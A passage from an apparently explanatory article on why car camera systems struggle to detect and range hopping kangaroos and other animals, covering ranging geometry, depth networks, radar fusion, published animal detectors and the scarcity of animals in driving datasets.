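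The feet are also off the ground for most of each hop. Kangaroos were in the air about 60% of the time on Cavagna and Legramandi's averages, and Kram and Dawson's curves imply 65% at the lowest speeds and 74% at the highest. The flat-ground assumption would therefore usually be wrong for a picture of a hopping kangaroo taken at a random moment.

### Distance from size

Apparent-size ranging doesn't need the ground at all. If an animal of real height H fills s pixels of the image from top to bottom, similar triangles give s/f = H/D, and therefore:

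D = f·H / s

*Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) describes apparent size and vertical position as the two most relevant cues for estimating an object's distance from a single image. Size has the advantage that a kangaroo that kept the same shape would fill as many pixels in the air as on the ground. But the software has to assume the animal's real height, and any error in that height produces the same percentage error in the distance.

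The software can get H wrong by misclassifying the animal. If it mistakes a kangaroo 1 m tall for a moose 2 m tall, it estimates the distance as 80 m when the animal is 40 m away. A change of posture can have the same effect even when the class is right. If the software assumes a height of 1.5 m and the kangaroo leans forward until it is only 1 m tall, the estimate jumps from 40 m to 60 m although the distance hasn't changed.

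The method in the Mobileye application estimates each vehicle's width instead of assuming a size. It first uses the vehicle's bottom edge in the image to estimate its distance, then uses that distance to convert the vehicle's width from pixels to metres. It smooths the width over many images and calculates later distances from the result. This works because a car's width is constant. For pedestrians, whose width changes as they turn, Stein and colleagues use height instead.

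A constant dimension is harder to find on a kangaroo, because its height and length both change as it moves. The application lists animals among the possible objects, but it works through the method only for vehicles and pedestrians. If the camera first detects the kangaroo in mid-air with its feet 20 cm up, the software will overestimate its size by 17%, and this error can persist after it lands. The smoothing is designed to settle over the first few seconds, but a car at 100 km/h covers 40 m in 1.4 seconds.

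There is weak evidence against the idea that changes in posture produced Pickett's pattern without any contribution from the ground. In *Postural adaptations may contribute to the unique locomotor energetics*, Thornton, Dick and colleagues (2025) used motion capture on 16 red and grey kangaroos hopping at 2.0–4.5 m/s. The hind legs were most folded halfway through each contact with the ground. If nothing else changed, this would make a kangaroo look shorter, and so further away, just after landing, which is the reverse of what Pickett reported. The evidence is weak because they measured leg posture only while the animals were on the ground, and the legs may fold even more in flight.

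Another approach is to calculate the time to contact without estimating distance. *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, by Dagan, Mano and colleagues, does this from vehicles' size and position in the image. An object of fixed size appears to grow as the car approaches, and the rate of growth gives the time left, whatever the object's real size. A kangaroo's height above the road wouldn't affect this calculation, but changes in its posture would. As the car closes from 40 m to 36 m, the image grows by about 11%. If the kangaroo's outline became 10% shorter in the same 0.15 seconds, its height in the image wouldn't grow.

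### Which cue a trained network uses

Instead of programming either formula, engineers can train a neural network on road images to estimate depth, and the network may learn to use either cue or both. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested four networks on images from KITTI, a widely used set of recordings made from a car.

Researchers tested four networks that estimate distance, using images into which they had pasted cars cut from other images, at up to three times the original distance. In one version they changed each car's size and position together, as happens in real life. In another they moved the car up towards the horizon without shrinking it, and the networks still estimated the distance roughly correctly. In a third they shrank the car but left its point of contact with the road where it was, and none of the four estimates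 changed. The networks had been trained in different ways, so the result probably isn't due to a quirk of one design.

In further experiments reported in their preprint, van Dijk and de Croon pasted triangles into road scenes and tested one of the networks, MonoDepth. Its distance estimates seemed to depend on the position of each triangle's lowest point. The network appears to have treated unfamiliar objects as though they were standing on the road. It would presumably overestimate the distance to a kangaroo in mid-air, although the experiments did not include one.

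A depth-estimation network trained on KITTI did not reliably detect a dog or a fridge, neither of which was in its training data. Where it missed them, its depth map showed flat road. Adding a dark shadow at the base made the network detect them, probably because nearly every car in KITTI has one underneath. An animal in mid-air has no shadow attached to its feet, so a network like this might miss it altogether, which is worse than misjudging its distance.

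These networks are now old. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, describes newer depth models that developers trained on tens of millions of images to overcome earlier models' poor results outside their training domains. More varied images could help with unfamiliar animals, but a model may still rely on vertical position, since it is a good guide to distance in most photographs.

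*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, October 2026) suggests that the habit of judging distance by vertical position can survive in much larger models, although it tested general vision-language models (which answer questions about images), not driving software. Zou and Marttinen asked eleven models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In computer-generated scenes, they could move an object up or down in the picture without changing which object was closer. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time when size and position both agreed with the true depth, and 42.8% of the time when vertical position pointed to the wrong object. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the second model followed the misleading cue almost every time.

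Position misled eight of the eleven models more than size did. The effect was smaller in real indoor photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 75.0% when position was misleading. In those photographs, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of the pairs with a clear difference in height, so vertical position is a useful cue for a model trained on ordinary images. It may be even more reliable on roads, because almost everything of interest stands on the ground.

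In a separate check on the misleading scenes, Zou and Marttinen could read the correct order from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representation of the two objects 99.0% of the time, but the model's answer often didn't match it. When they strengthened that internal signal, the model's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. Better depth information may therefore not be enough if the final decision still depends on where the feet are in the picture.

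Some recent detectors deliberately use the ground to estimate distance. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) estimates the bottom centre of each object and looks up the depth of the road at that point, which helps when the camera's height differs from that used in training. This is a sensible reference for a car, but when an animal is in mid-air, the road at that point in the image is farther away than the animal.

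### Moose on level ground and on hills

A moose with a hoof on a level road has z = 0, so flat-ground ranging gives the right distance however long its legs are. Walking doesn't change this, and trotting may not change it much. In Cavagna and Legramandi's data, trotting rams braked and pushed for almost all of each step, so they spent no measurable time in the air. Galloping could make a difference, but Volvo's film from the safari park probably contained few galloping moose. Gilboy is therefore right that moose on level ground would not have exposed the fault.

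On a hill, the road where the moose stands may be half a metre higher than the road under the car. Then z is again 0.5 m, and a moose at 40 m appears to be at 62 m. An average slope of only 1.25% between them is enough to cause this. If the road is half a metre lower, the moose appears to be at 29 m. When the car's nose dips by half a degree, everything ahead moves up in the image, and an animal at 40 m appears to be at 53 m unless the software corrects for the dip.

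A 10 cm hop at 40 m has the same effect as a change of about 0.14 degrees in the camera's pitch. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the feet move by 2.5 pixels in the image. An error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 1.2 m at 40 m, and by nearly 5 m at 80 m. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, by Stein, Mano and Shashua, examines how the geometry limits the accuracy of distance and closing speed. Any engineer who had tested flat-ground ranging on real roads would have had to deal with errors of this size well before encountering a kangaroo. Even cars cause them, because the underside of a car is typically 30–40 cm above the road, and software that mistakes it for the point of contact overestimates the distance.

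Correcting for slope and pitch may not correct the error caused by a hop. The Mobileye application updates the position of the horizon using lane markings, the movement of points on the road and, where available, a sensor for the car's pitch. These describe the car and the road, so they don't change when a kangaroo leaves the ground. The application also includes a check that the object's bottom edge moves consistently with earlier images and with the object's change in size. During a hop, the feet can move up in the image while the body gets bigger, so this check might catch the error, or it might discard a correct detection.

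Trained networks may not fully correct for pitch either. Van Dijk and de Croon simulated pitch changes of about 2–3 degrees in either direction by cropping images at different heights, and all four networks underestimated the shift in the horizon. In MonoDepth's depth maps, the horizon moved by about 70% of the true amount, and the estimated distances to obstacles also changed.

### Why radar might not have settled it

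In Volvo's 2010 pedestrian system, the radar measured an object's distance and the camera identified the object. Radar doesn't rely on the ground to measure distance, so by this description a kangaroo's hop shouldn't have affected the measurement, provided the radar detected the animal.

What follows is inference, because Volvo doesn't appear to have published how its software combined the two sensors for large animals.

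The simplest possibility is that the radar had the right distance and the camera didn't recognise the kangaroo. Thomas Broberg, a safety adviser at Volvo, said in the 2010 release that automatic braking required the object to be "confirmed by both the radar and the camera". In Volvo Cars' *Pedestrian and Cyclist Detection with full auto brake* (2013), the radar finds an object and the camera then confirms that it is a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. If the animal system worked the same way, the camera's failure to recognise the kangaroo would have prevented braking regardless of any error in distance.

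A second possibility is that the hop led to conflicting distances from the two sensors. Sensor fusion has to match each object in the image with a radar echo, usually by comparing their direction, distance and speed. With the kangaroo's feet 0.5 m off the ground at the top of a hop, the radar would measure a distance of 36 m and a closing speed of 28 m/s, while the camera estimate would be 56 m and the animal would seem to have receded. The software might treat these as two objects, each confirmed by only one sensor. Engineers could allow a larger mismatch, but then the software might match the kangaroo with the echo from a roadside post. With the feet only 0.1 m off the ground, the two distances differ by about 3 m, which a reasonable tolerance should cover.

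Repeatedly losing the match could also cause delays. Fusion software often treats a result as reliable only after tracking the object through several images. If it lost the match at every hop, it might have to start again about twice a second.

It is also possible that Pickett was describing the camera's estimate alone, from film that engineers replayed without matching radar data. The distance could then have jumped about as he said, even if a car using both camera and radar would have measured it correctly. Or the radar may sometimes have failed to pick out the animal, since a kangaroo reflects radio waves less strongly than a car does.

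If a complete car failed to brake, the most likely reason seems to be that it did not recognise the animal. This explanation does not depend on how high the kangaroo hops, and Pickett himself told ABC News that identifying the kangaroo came first. The mismatch between sensors is plausible mainly if the feet rise much more than the body does or if Volvo's tolerance was strict. Flat-ground ranging better explains what the engineers noticed than what the car would have done.

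### Stereo cameras and lidar

With a stereo pair of cameras, nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones, and similar triangles again give the distance:

D = f·B / d

Here B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. The formula doesn't include the animal's height above the road or its real size. With the cameras 30 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a kangaroo at 40 m shifts by 7.5 pixels. A half-pixel error would put it at about 38 m or 43 m. This error is about as large as the one from a 10 cm hop in flat-ground ranging, but it wouldn't rise and fall with each hop. Stereo needs light, and the two cameras have to stay accurately aligned.

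Lidar doesn't need an assumption about the road either, and it works in the dark. If enough lidar points landed on the kangaroo, they could also reveal the error in flat-ground ranging by showing the gap between the animal's feet and the road.

Both sensors measure how far away a kangaroo is, but the software still has to tell the animal from a bush or a signpost. The shape formed by the depth measurements can help, and researchers have built an experimental kangaroo detector that uses depth images.

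## Experiments with detectors built for one kind of animal

Researchers tend to build a detector for whichever animal causes trouble on local roads: moose in Sweden, deer in Minnesota, cows in India, and eventually kangaroos in Australia. Unlike Volvo, they usually publish their scores, so their experiments show fairly well which parts of the task are hard. However, most of the scores come from still pictures, in which animals are often easier to detect than on a dark road.

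### Early detectors

Handel, Yao and colleagues (2009), in *Far Infrared Camera Platform and Experiments for Moose Early Warning Systems*, built a thermal camera system from ordinary consumer electronics to warn drivers of moose. They tested it with a horse because they couldn't make moose cross a road when needed. *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks* (Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi, 2018) reports that the horse was Icelandic, carried a rider, and stood still at a set distance in most of the nine test scenarios. The software looked for anything above a fixed brightness, which would have had to be changed for a different camera or climate.

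Zhou (2013), in *Thermal Image-Based Deer Detection to Reduce Accidents Due to Deer-Vehicle Collisions*, developed a roadside thermal camera for Minnesota. Most of the training pictures came from a zoo in Duluth in winter, including a January day when it was about −29 °C and the deer were far brighter than the snow around them. The software threw away the darker parts of each picture and kept bright patches with roughly the size and proportions of a deer seen from the side. It then compared the pattern of edges in each patch with examples of deer and other objects. (Engineers call the edge pattern a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, and the classifier that Zhou used a support vector machine, or SVM.)

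Zhou tested the detector on 1,500 pictures containing 1,473 deer, all side-on. It missed 54 deer and raised 32 false alarms, giving a recall of 96% and a precision of 98%. Most of the false alarms were warm rocks or buildings that resembled a deer's body without the legs. The test pictures came from the same zoo and roadsides as the training pictures, so the detector would probably do worse elsewhere, and even worse on a deer facing the camera.

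Mammeri and colleagues used ordinary cameras to detect moose and deer. Saleh and colleagues point out that the pictures showed the animals from the side, in full view and in daylight, whereas drivers usually hit kangaroos at dusk or at night. Gupta, Chand and Kavati (2020) report in *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* that Sharma and Shah's detector for Indian roads reached an accuracy of 82.5% but worked only on cows.

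Gupta and colleagues instead took a network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs, including some of cows and dogs, and ran it on dashcam videos from YouTube. Its average precision was 79.5% for cows and 81.1% for dogs. The comparison is loose because accuracy and average precision are different measures, but a purpose-built detector may not be worth building for common animals. Kangaroos are a harder case because there were very few labelled pictures of them in traffic.

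### A kangaroo detector trained on simulated animals

Saleh and colleagues, who worked at Deakin University in Victoria, got round the shortage by simulating the pictures. (Their paper cites BBC News' article about Volvo as evidence that kangaroos were a problem for "highly and fully automated vehicles", so the press's confusion of driver assistance with automated driving had reached the research literature. It doesn't affect the experiment.)

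The researchers used depth images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. A stereo camera or a lidar can produce these images. They decided against thermal cameras partly because such cameras have trouble with heat.

To get realistic movement, they recorded kangaroos standing, walking and hopping with motion capture and applied the recordings to a 3D kangaroo model. They put the model into four simulated stretches of highway, with trees, buildings, electricity poles and other vehicles. The animals mostly hopped. Typically a kangaroo stood or walked beside the road, perhaps behind a tree, and then suddenly hopped across. Four virtual cameras, at about the height of a car's camera, followed each kangaroo from the front, the back and both sides, at distances of 10–50 m.

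The simulator could scan the kangaroos without the background, so software could draw an exact rectangle around each animal without anyone labelling the images by hand. This produced 17,000 images with one to four kangaroos in each. Saleh and colleagues trained their detector on 12,000 of them (elsewhere the paper gives 15,000) and kept 5,000 from different simulated scenes for testing. They also added noise and distortion because real depth sensors are noisy.

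Saleh and colleagues used a region-based network called Faster R-CNN. One part of it picks out 300 rectangles in the image that might contain an object. Another part checks each rectangle for a kangaroo and adjusts the edges. Both parts use the output of the same 13 image-processing layers, which saves time. For comparison, they also trained a similar network with only five such layers, and an older HOG and SVM method resembling those of Zhou and Mammeri. Their computer couldn't train the older method on the full training set, so they trained three separate copies, for side, front and back views.

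The table gives each detector's average precision in per cent.

| Detector | Simulated, all views | Side | Front | Back | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOG and SVM | 54.5 | 81.1 | 59.8 | 76.6 | 20.0 |
| Five-layer network | 89.3 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 | 54.7 |
| 13-layer network | 92.1 | 92.5 | 81.6 | 72.2 | 86.2 |

The older method did worse on all the views together than on any one of them, presumably because its three copies ran side by side and each could raise false alarms on pictures meant for the other two. Its 20% on real images isn't a fair measure of Zhou's detector, which used thermal pictures, where a warm animal stands out.

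The 13-layer network did worst on kangaroos seen from behind, where the older method beat it. Saleh and colleagues attribute this to the small number of back views in the test set. But a small test set makes a score less certain, not necessarily lower, so a shortage of back views in the training images seems a better explanation. The weakness doesn't show in the overall score of 92.1%, which is almost the same as the score for side views. A kangaroo crossing the road is side-on to the car, but its back faces the car if it bounds away along the road.

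For the real images, Saleh and colleagues used a Microsoft Kinect to collect just over 250 depth images of kangaroos in an urban traffic environment at night, and labelled them by hand. They did not retrain the network on these images. The 13-layer network scored only six percentage points lower on them than on the simulated images, while the five-layer network scored nearly 35 points lower. This is good evidence that a network can learn to recognise kangaroos from simulated images.

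Saleh and colleagues' test on real kangaroos used a Microsoft Kinect, so it is not good evidence of how the detector would perform in a car on a highway. Microsoft designed the Kinect to follow people playing video games in a living room, and it measures depth reliably only out to about 4 or 5 metres. A car at 100 km/h covers that distance in less than 0.2 seconds. Saleh and colleagues don't give the distances to the real kangaroos, but the animals were probably closer than any in the simulation, where the minimum was 10 metres, so they would have filled more of the image and been easier to detect.

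The 250 images could also show only a few individual animals. The network processed nine images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, so a car at 100 km/h would travel about 3 m between images. Saleh and colleagues planned to test the network on cheaper hardware that would fit in a vehicle.

The scores also leave Pickett's question open. Most of the simulated kangaroos hopped, but Saleh and colleagues divided their results only by viewpoint, not by movement, so it is unclear whether hopping kangaroos were harder for the network to detect than standing ones. They also didn't test distance estimates, because a depth image already contains the distance.

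### Five months of cassowaries

Li and colleagues ran their cassowary detector beside a road in Far North Queensland from February to June 2024. When it detected a bird on or near the road, a message sign warned approaching drivers.

Li and colleagues began with 89 colour pictures of cassowaries from the internet and seven thermal ones. To find the birds in these pictures, they used a vision-language model that searches an image for whatever the user describes in words. Such models aren't very good at finding cassowaries, which are rare in their training data, so the team also searched for related terms, such as "flightless bird", "ratite" (the group that includes ostriches and emus) and "black flightless bird". The software kept the best score from any term and removed overlapping detection rectangles. On pictures from the roadside cameras, this raised the model's mean average precision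 from 68.3% to 79.5%.

Related terms can also cause mistakes. Li and colleagues tried the same method on 19 everyday classes, and it improved the results for 17 of them. It worsened the results for cows and sheep, because the terms for sheep included "llama" and "ibex".

Another model then cut the cassowaries out of the internet pictures, and software pasted them onto backgrounds from the roadside cameras. Li and colleagues used these composites to train a smaller detector that could run on a computer beside the road. It detected very little, but it found some real cassowaries. The roadside computer sent about 1.5% of its recordings to a server, mostly the detector's correct detections and false alarms. The larger model on the server labelled them, using a strict threshold to avoid wrong labels, and Li and colleagues retrained the small detector on the composites and the new pictures. They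 did this nine times, and nobody had to label the training pictures by hand.

The table shows results for five of the ten versions on the same test set of 3,127 colour pictures from 38 sightings. Each percentage is the share of a sighting's pictures in which the detector found the bird, averaged over the sightings. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector raised a false alarm in fewer than 0.4% of pictures without a cassowary.

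| Version trained (2024) | Within 100 m | 100–200 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, composites only | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 18 March | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| 8 April | 54.5% | 17.1% |
| 26 April | 73.7% | 29.9% |
| 18 June | 78.5% | 30.0% |

Training on the composites alone was nearly useless, whereas the Deakin network did well on real images after training only on simulated ones. The results differ partly because the two teams used different scores and the Kinect pictures were probably taken at close range. Another likely reason is that depth images show shape but not colour, shadow or feathers, so a simulated kangaroo looks more like a real one. The Deakin team also simulated whole movements, while Li and colleagues used cut-outs from 89 photographs.

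Improvement was slower at longer distances. Between 100 and 200 m, the detector still missed the bird in 70% of pictures at the end. For automatic braking on a dry road this might not matter much, since a car at 100 km/h needs about 48 m to stop at 8 m/s². On snow, at 0.35 times the acceleration of gravity, it needs about 112 m. (Cassowaries don't live anywhere with snow, but moose do.)

From 30 April, Li and colleagues used the 26 April version to control the sign. Over 62 days, the system correctly reported cassowaries 194 times, missed six and raised 59 false alarms. Its recall was 97% and its precision 77%, even though the same version found the bird in only 73.7% of nearby pictures.

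The two results differ because a sighting lasts for many pictures and the system doesn't need to detect the bird in all of them. The two colour cameras together took 1.4 million pictures between 6 am and 7 pm each day, or about 30 a second. If a detector has a 30% chance of finding a bird in each picture, and the chances are independent, it will find the bird at least once in ten pictures 97% of the time. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because a bird behind a bush in one picture is usually still behind it in the next. But the bird may come out or walk closer, and then the detector gets many more attempts.

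Combining results from successive pictures and different cameras before raising an alert also reduced false alarms. This version's false-alarm rate of 0.35% per picture in the test would mean about 4,900 pictures with false alarms a day, but the system averaged less than one false event a day. Part of the gap may be because the test pictures were harder than average, since the roadside computer mostly sent pictures in which it had detected something. Vehicles, people, plants, other animals and shadows caused most of the false alarms, and the same object often caused several. False alarms became more common when the weather changed in early June, because the detector was trained on pictures taken in March and April.

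The recall of 97% is probably a little high. The detector first reported the sightings, and people then checked them against the video. They found the six misses by looking through recordings, but they could easily have overlooked other birds that the system never noticed. The 200 sightings may also include the same few cassowaries many times.

Detecting animals is harder from a car than with this roadside system. The roadside cameras always pointed at the same trees and stretch of road, and Li and colleagues trained the detector on pictures from those cameras. A car's camera has a new background every second, it shakes and tilts, and its pictures may be blurred. One roadside camera had a field of view of only 10 degrees, which makes distant birds larger in the image, but a car that relied on such a narrow view would miss an animal coming in from the side. The roadside system may have a minute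 to detect a cassowary standing beside the road, but a car at 100 km/h covers the last 100 m in 3.6 seconds.

A false alarm also matters more in a car that brakes by itself. Counting only the hours from 6 am to 7 pm, the roadside system raised one false alarm about every 14 hours. At that rate, someone who drove an hour a day would get one roughly every two weeks. That is tolerable for a message sign, but not for a car that brakes hard on a highway with a truck behind it.

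### Thermal cameras on moving vehicles

*FIR-based Future Trajectory Prediction in Nighttime Autonomous Driving* (Rahimpour, Fallahinia and colleagues, 2023) describes a deer detector developed by engineers at Ford and a colleague at the University of Utah. They put a thermal camera in the grille of a pickup truck and drove around rural Michigan at night. They labelled deer in 26,127 images, and their detector reached an average precision of 95% on 6,000 test images. Although the title refers to autonomous driving, the system would warn a driver or trigger automatic emergency braking, so it could equally be used for driver assistance.

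They list the limits of Volvo's Large Animal Detection, such as needing to see the animal from the side and moving normally, and write that their system overcomes them all. They did not test the two systems side by side. They also give no scores by distance or viewpoint, although they show examples of deer that are far away or partly hidden. If they labelled every frame from the camera, which records 30 a second, the 26,127 images would come from less than 15 minutes of video, so many may be nearly identical.

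The camera's resolution, 640 × 480 pixels over a 50-degree view, limits its range. By the geometry used for apparent-size ranging, a deer 1 m tall appears about 23 pixels tall at 30 m and only 7 at 100 m. Grass hid the deer's legs in most cases, which would also make flat-ground ranging less accurate.

Rahimpour and colleagues also tried to predict where a deer would go. From two seconds of video, their software predicted the animal's position in the image one second later, using its past movement, the motion of its body, the surrounding scene and the truck's own motion. The average scaled error (not in metres) was 0.13, compared with 0.42 for a simpler method that used only past positions. For predictions four seconds ahead, the error rose to 0.41. Needing two seconds of video is also a problem, since a car at 100 km/h travels 56 m in that time.

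In *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing*, Puppala, Sarasua and colleagues (2025) tested a complete warning system in the field. They attached a cheap thermal camera to a car's windscreen wiper, outside the car because ordinary car glass blocks the infrared that the camera measures. They drove slowly round a neighbourhood in Mars Hill, North Carolina, for four days in April 2025, in clear weather, heavy rain and fog, and collected about 40,000 images. After discarding blurred and repetitive ones, they labelled 12,037. On 910 test images, their detector had an average precision of 98.8%, a precision of 95.4% and a recall of 96.0%.

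They then went back to Mars Hill and drove with the system at twilight and at night.

| Distance to the deer | Accuracy in the field |
|---|---|
| Under 6 m | 87–98% |
| 6–15 m | 83–88% |
| 15–21 m | 70–83% |
| 24–30 m | 65–75% |
| Over 30 m | Variable |

Puppala and colleagues don't define accuracy here. They report a network confidence of 82% for one fully visible deer more than 15 m away, so the figures in the table may be confidence scores rather than the share of deer detected. Either way, performance fell with distance. The test images gave a better result partly because 70% of the labelled images showed deer within about 18 m, and the researchers had already removed blurred images.

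The system normally issued an alert less than 0.1 seconds after detection, and at worst 0.16 seconds after. But its effective range was only about 30 m. A driver with the 1.2-second reaction time that Volvo gave would travel 33 m at 100 km/h before starting to brake, so the warning would come too late. It could still help someone driving slowly through a neighbourhood like this one. Puppala and colleagues acknowledge that range is the main limitation and expect a better camera to improve it. Their system also sends the warning by radio to other vehicles, which gives the drivers behind more time.

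Most of the misses were deer facing away from the car, with no head or neck visible, or deer behind thick vegetation. The Deakin network also did worst on animals seen from behind, and Volvo's manuals exclude animals facing towards or away from the car. The animals and sensors differ, so the viewpoint itself is probably the problem. From behind, a deer is a narrow upright shape with little to distinguish it from a post or a tree trunk.

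Hot weather also reduced accuracy, to 75–80% above about 32 °C. The false-alarm rate rose from under 2% to 8–12%, mainly because the detector mistook warm roadside rocks for animals, as Zhou's had. Puppala and colleagues argue that this matters little, since most deer collisions happen at cooler times of day. It may matter more in inland Australia, where summer temperatures can be that high at dusk, when kangaroos come out to feed.

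In the same experiment, an ordinary camera was less than 60% accurate at night. A thermal camera therefore seems clearly better for detecting deer in the dark, at least in cool weather and at short range.

### The shortage of thermal pictures

Thermal pictures of animals are scarce, and some researchers have tried to manage with very few. In *Saving Christmas* (March 2026), Kämä and Peltonen photographed reindeer at a Finnish zoo with a thermal camera attached to a phone. Their network, trained on public pictures of deer and people, only had to decide whether a picture showed a reindeer or a person. The best version was right 99.8% of the time on a test set that included the zoo reindeer.

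When Kämä and Peltonen swapped the two sets, training on the zoo reindeer and testing on the public deer, the best result was 88%, and five of the 15 runs were no better than guessing. Even the best result is hard to interpret because the animal and human pictures came from different collections, with different cameras, so the network may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. The network was also never given pictures of an empty road. Kämä and Peltonen have not yet tested it in a vehicle.

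In *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions*, Momoh and Ahmed (2026) converted 514 ordinary photographs of deer, sables and weasels into imitation thermal pictures. The best detector trained on these reached a mean average precision of 96.1%. They also trained detectors on 60 real thermal pictures, supplemented with flipped, distorted and blurred copies, and the best of these reached 98.8%.

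Momoh and Ahmed tested the detectors trained on imitation pictures only on other imitation pictures, so these figures don't show that imitation pictures can replace real ones. The Deakin team did test a detector trained on simulated kangaroos on real ones. Momoh and Ahmed plan to test on independent thermal pictures, and later in a vehicle at night. When they required the rectangles to fit the animals more closely, the best score on imitation pictures dropped to 74.0%, compared with 95.7% on real ones, probably because the conversion blurs the animals' outlines.

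The Swedish safety company Autoliv had already dealt with the shortage by recording far more animals. Its work grew out of a project that mainly targeted the deer family, including moose, because these animals cause over 90% of animal accidents in Sweden, according to Vinnova's *Night Vision Animal Detection for Active Safety*. For the commercial product, *Night vision animal detection* (Forslund and Bjärkefur, 2014) describes thousands of hours of thermal video from around the world. Audi, BMW and Daimler used the system, the first in-car animal detection system to reach customers, to highlight animals on a screen and warn the driver.

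Forslund and Bjärkefur published no recall or average precision, as Kämä and Peltonen point out. The only figure they gave was the false detection rate that carmakers had accepted, one a year. This standard is far stricter than the cassowary system met, and it may explain why the software followed an animal through several images before warning the driver. It is also uncertain whether drivers brake in time after such a warning. A review by Caltrans, California's transport department, found no research on how drivers respond to animal alerts from in-car thermal systems.

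Popular Science's *Infrared Car System Spots Wildlife On The Road From 500 Feet Away* (2013) reported that the Mercedes version recognised cows, moose, horses, deer, camels and wild boar, after Autoliv had catalogued thousands of animals on five continents. The list did not include kangaroos, but the system may still have detected some, since its developers wrote that it could detect "almost all relevant animals" and did not name the exceptions.

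## Which animals the training data contain, and results on animals they lack

Autoliv could afford to film animals on five continents, but most researchers rely on public data sets, in which people have labelled objects by hand using a list of classes chosen by the data set's makers. Carmakers also have private recordings, so we can't tell from the public lists what Volvo or any other company trained on. But the lists do determine what researchers measure when they compare detectors, and in most driving data sets animals have little or no effect on the results.

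### Nine class lists

| Data set | Where the pictures come from | Animal classes | Do animals count in the main scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Everyday photographs, not only roads | Ten, from bird to giraffe | Yes |
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | None | No |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | None | No |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | "Animal" (787 boxes) | No |
| Waymo Open | US cities | "Ground animal" and "bird", in pixel labels only | Only when software labels every pixel |
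| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | "Dog" and "animal" | Dogs only |
| Mapillary Vistas | Worldwide | "Ground animal" and "bird" | Yes |
| Indian Driving Dataset | Bangalore, Hyderabad and their outskirts | "Animal" (very few pixels) | Yes, but coarser levels group them with people |
| Zenseact Open Dataset | 14 European countries | "Animal" (far rarer than vehicles) | Not in the published camera tests |

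None of the nine has a class for moose, deer or kangaroos. COCO comes closest to a list of species. Its first release included 80 of the 91 categories chosen for it, according to *Microsoft COCO* (2014). *Highlighting What Matters* (2025) lists the ten animals among those 80: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. Some of the dashcam videos that Gupta and colleagues collected came from Australia, but their network had learned its classes from COCO, so it would have labelled any kangaroo it detected as something else.

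KITTI's eight classes cover vehicles, people and miscellaneous objects, but not animals. Cityscapes has no animal class either, and later researchers applied its class list to other datasets so that they could compare results. KITTI-STEP, a video version of KITTI, uses the 19 Cityscapes classes. *Scene-Centric Unsupervised Video Panoptic Segmentation* (2026) describes converting Waymo's labels to the Cityscapes classes, which left 16 categories. The conversion drops Waymo's animal labels because Cityscapes has no equivalent.

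*Argoverse 2* (2023) reports that its dataset has 30 labelled classes, 26 of which the benchmark scores. Those 26 include "dog" but not "animal". Mapillary Vistas is the driving dataset most likely to contain a kangaroo, because its 25,000 street images come from all over the world, but the kangaroo would be labelled "ground animal", the same as a dog or a cow.

*Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) describes 100,000 pictures taken between northern Sweden and Italy, a range that includes moose country. Zenseact develops driving software for Volvo Cars. All animals in the dataset share one class with no subdivisions, whereas traffic signs have 156 classes, including one for a polar bear warning. Alibeigi and colleagues trained their camera-based detectors only on vehicles, pedestrians and "vulnerable vehicles" such as bicycles, which suited their experiment on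 whether blurring faces and number plates harms detection. Their main camera results therefore don't cover moose. In a separate test of 3D detection with more classes, nearly half of the classes had an average precision below 10%.

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Indian Driving Dataset, which includes an animal class because animals are a normal part of traffic in India. One of the paper's example pictures shows a herd of buffalo on the road at dusk. The labels have four levels of detail, and "Animal" is a separate class at the finest level. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) notes that the coarsest level has only seven classes, one of which is "Living Things". Software that mistakes a cow for a person is therefore counted as wrong at the finest level but right at the coarsest. The coarse label may often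 be good enough for automatic emergency braking.

### How rare a labelled animal is

For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving, partly to include rare classes such as ambulances and animals. They labelled 23 classes. For the official detection contest, they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 labels, which left ten. Animals were among the classes they removed, along with strollers and wheelchairs, so missing an animal does not lower a detector's score in the contest.

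*NuScenes Dataset*, a summary of the data, lists 1,166,187 boxes, which are three-dimensional outlines around objects. Of these, 787 (0.07%) are around animals and 493,322 are around cars, or over 600 car boxes for each animal box. Caesar and colleagues report 1.4 million boxes in total, so these counts seem to leave out the 150 scenes reserved for testing.

The other 850 scenes last about 4.7 hours. At two labelled frames a second, they contain 34,000 frames, with one animal box for every 43 frames and an average of 14 or 15 cars in each frame. An animal that stays in view for 10 seconds gets 20 boxes. If that is typical, the 787 boxes show only about 40 different animals, or roughly eight an hour. The scenes are not typical driving, since Caesar and colleagues selected them from 15 hours of recordings. If the recordings they left out had no animals, the rate over the full 15 hours would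 be about three an hour.

Most of the 40 animals were probably pets and birds, since the cars drove in Boston and Singapore. To pass the threshold of 10,000 animal labels, the team would have needed about 60 hours of scenes in which animals appeared as often as they did in these, and the scenes would still have shown only city streets. A network could learn a lot about dogs on leads from such data, but very little about deer at the edge of a forest.

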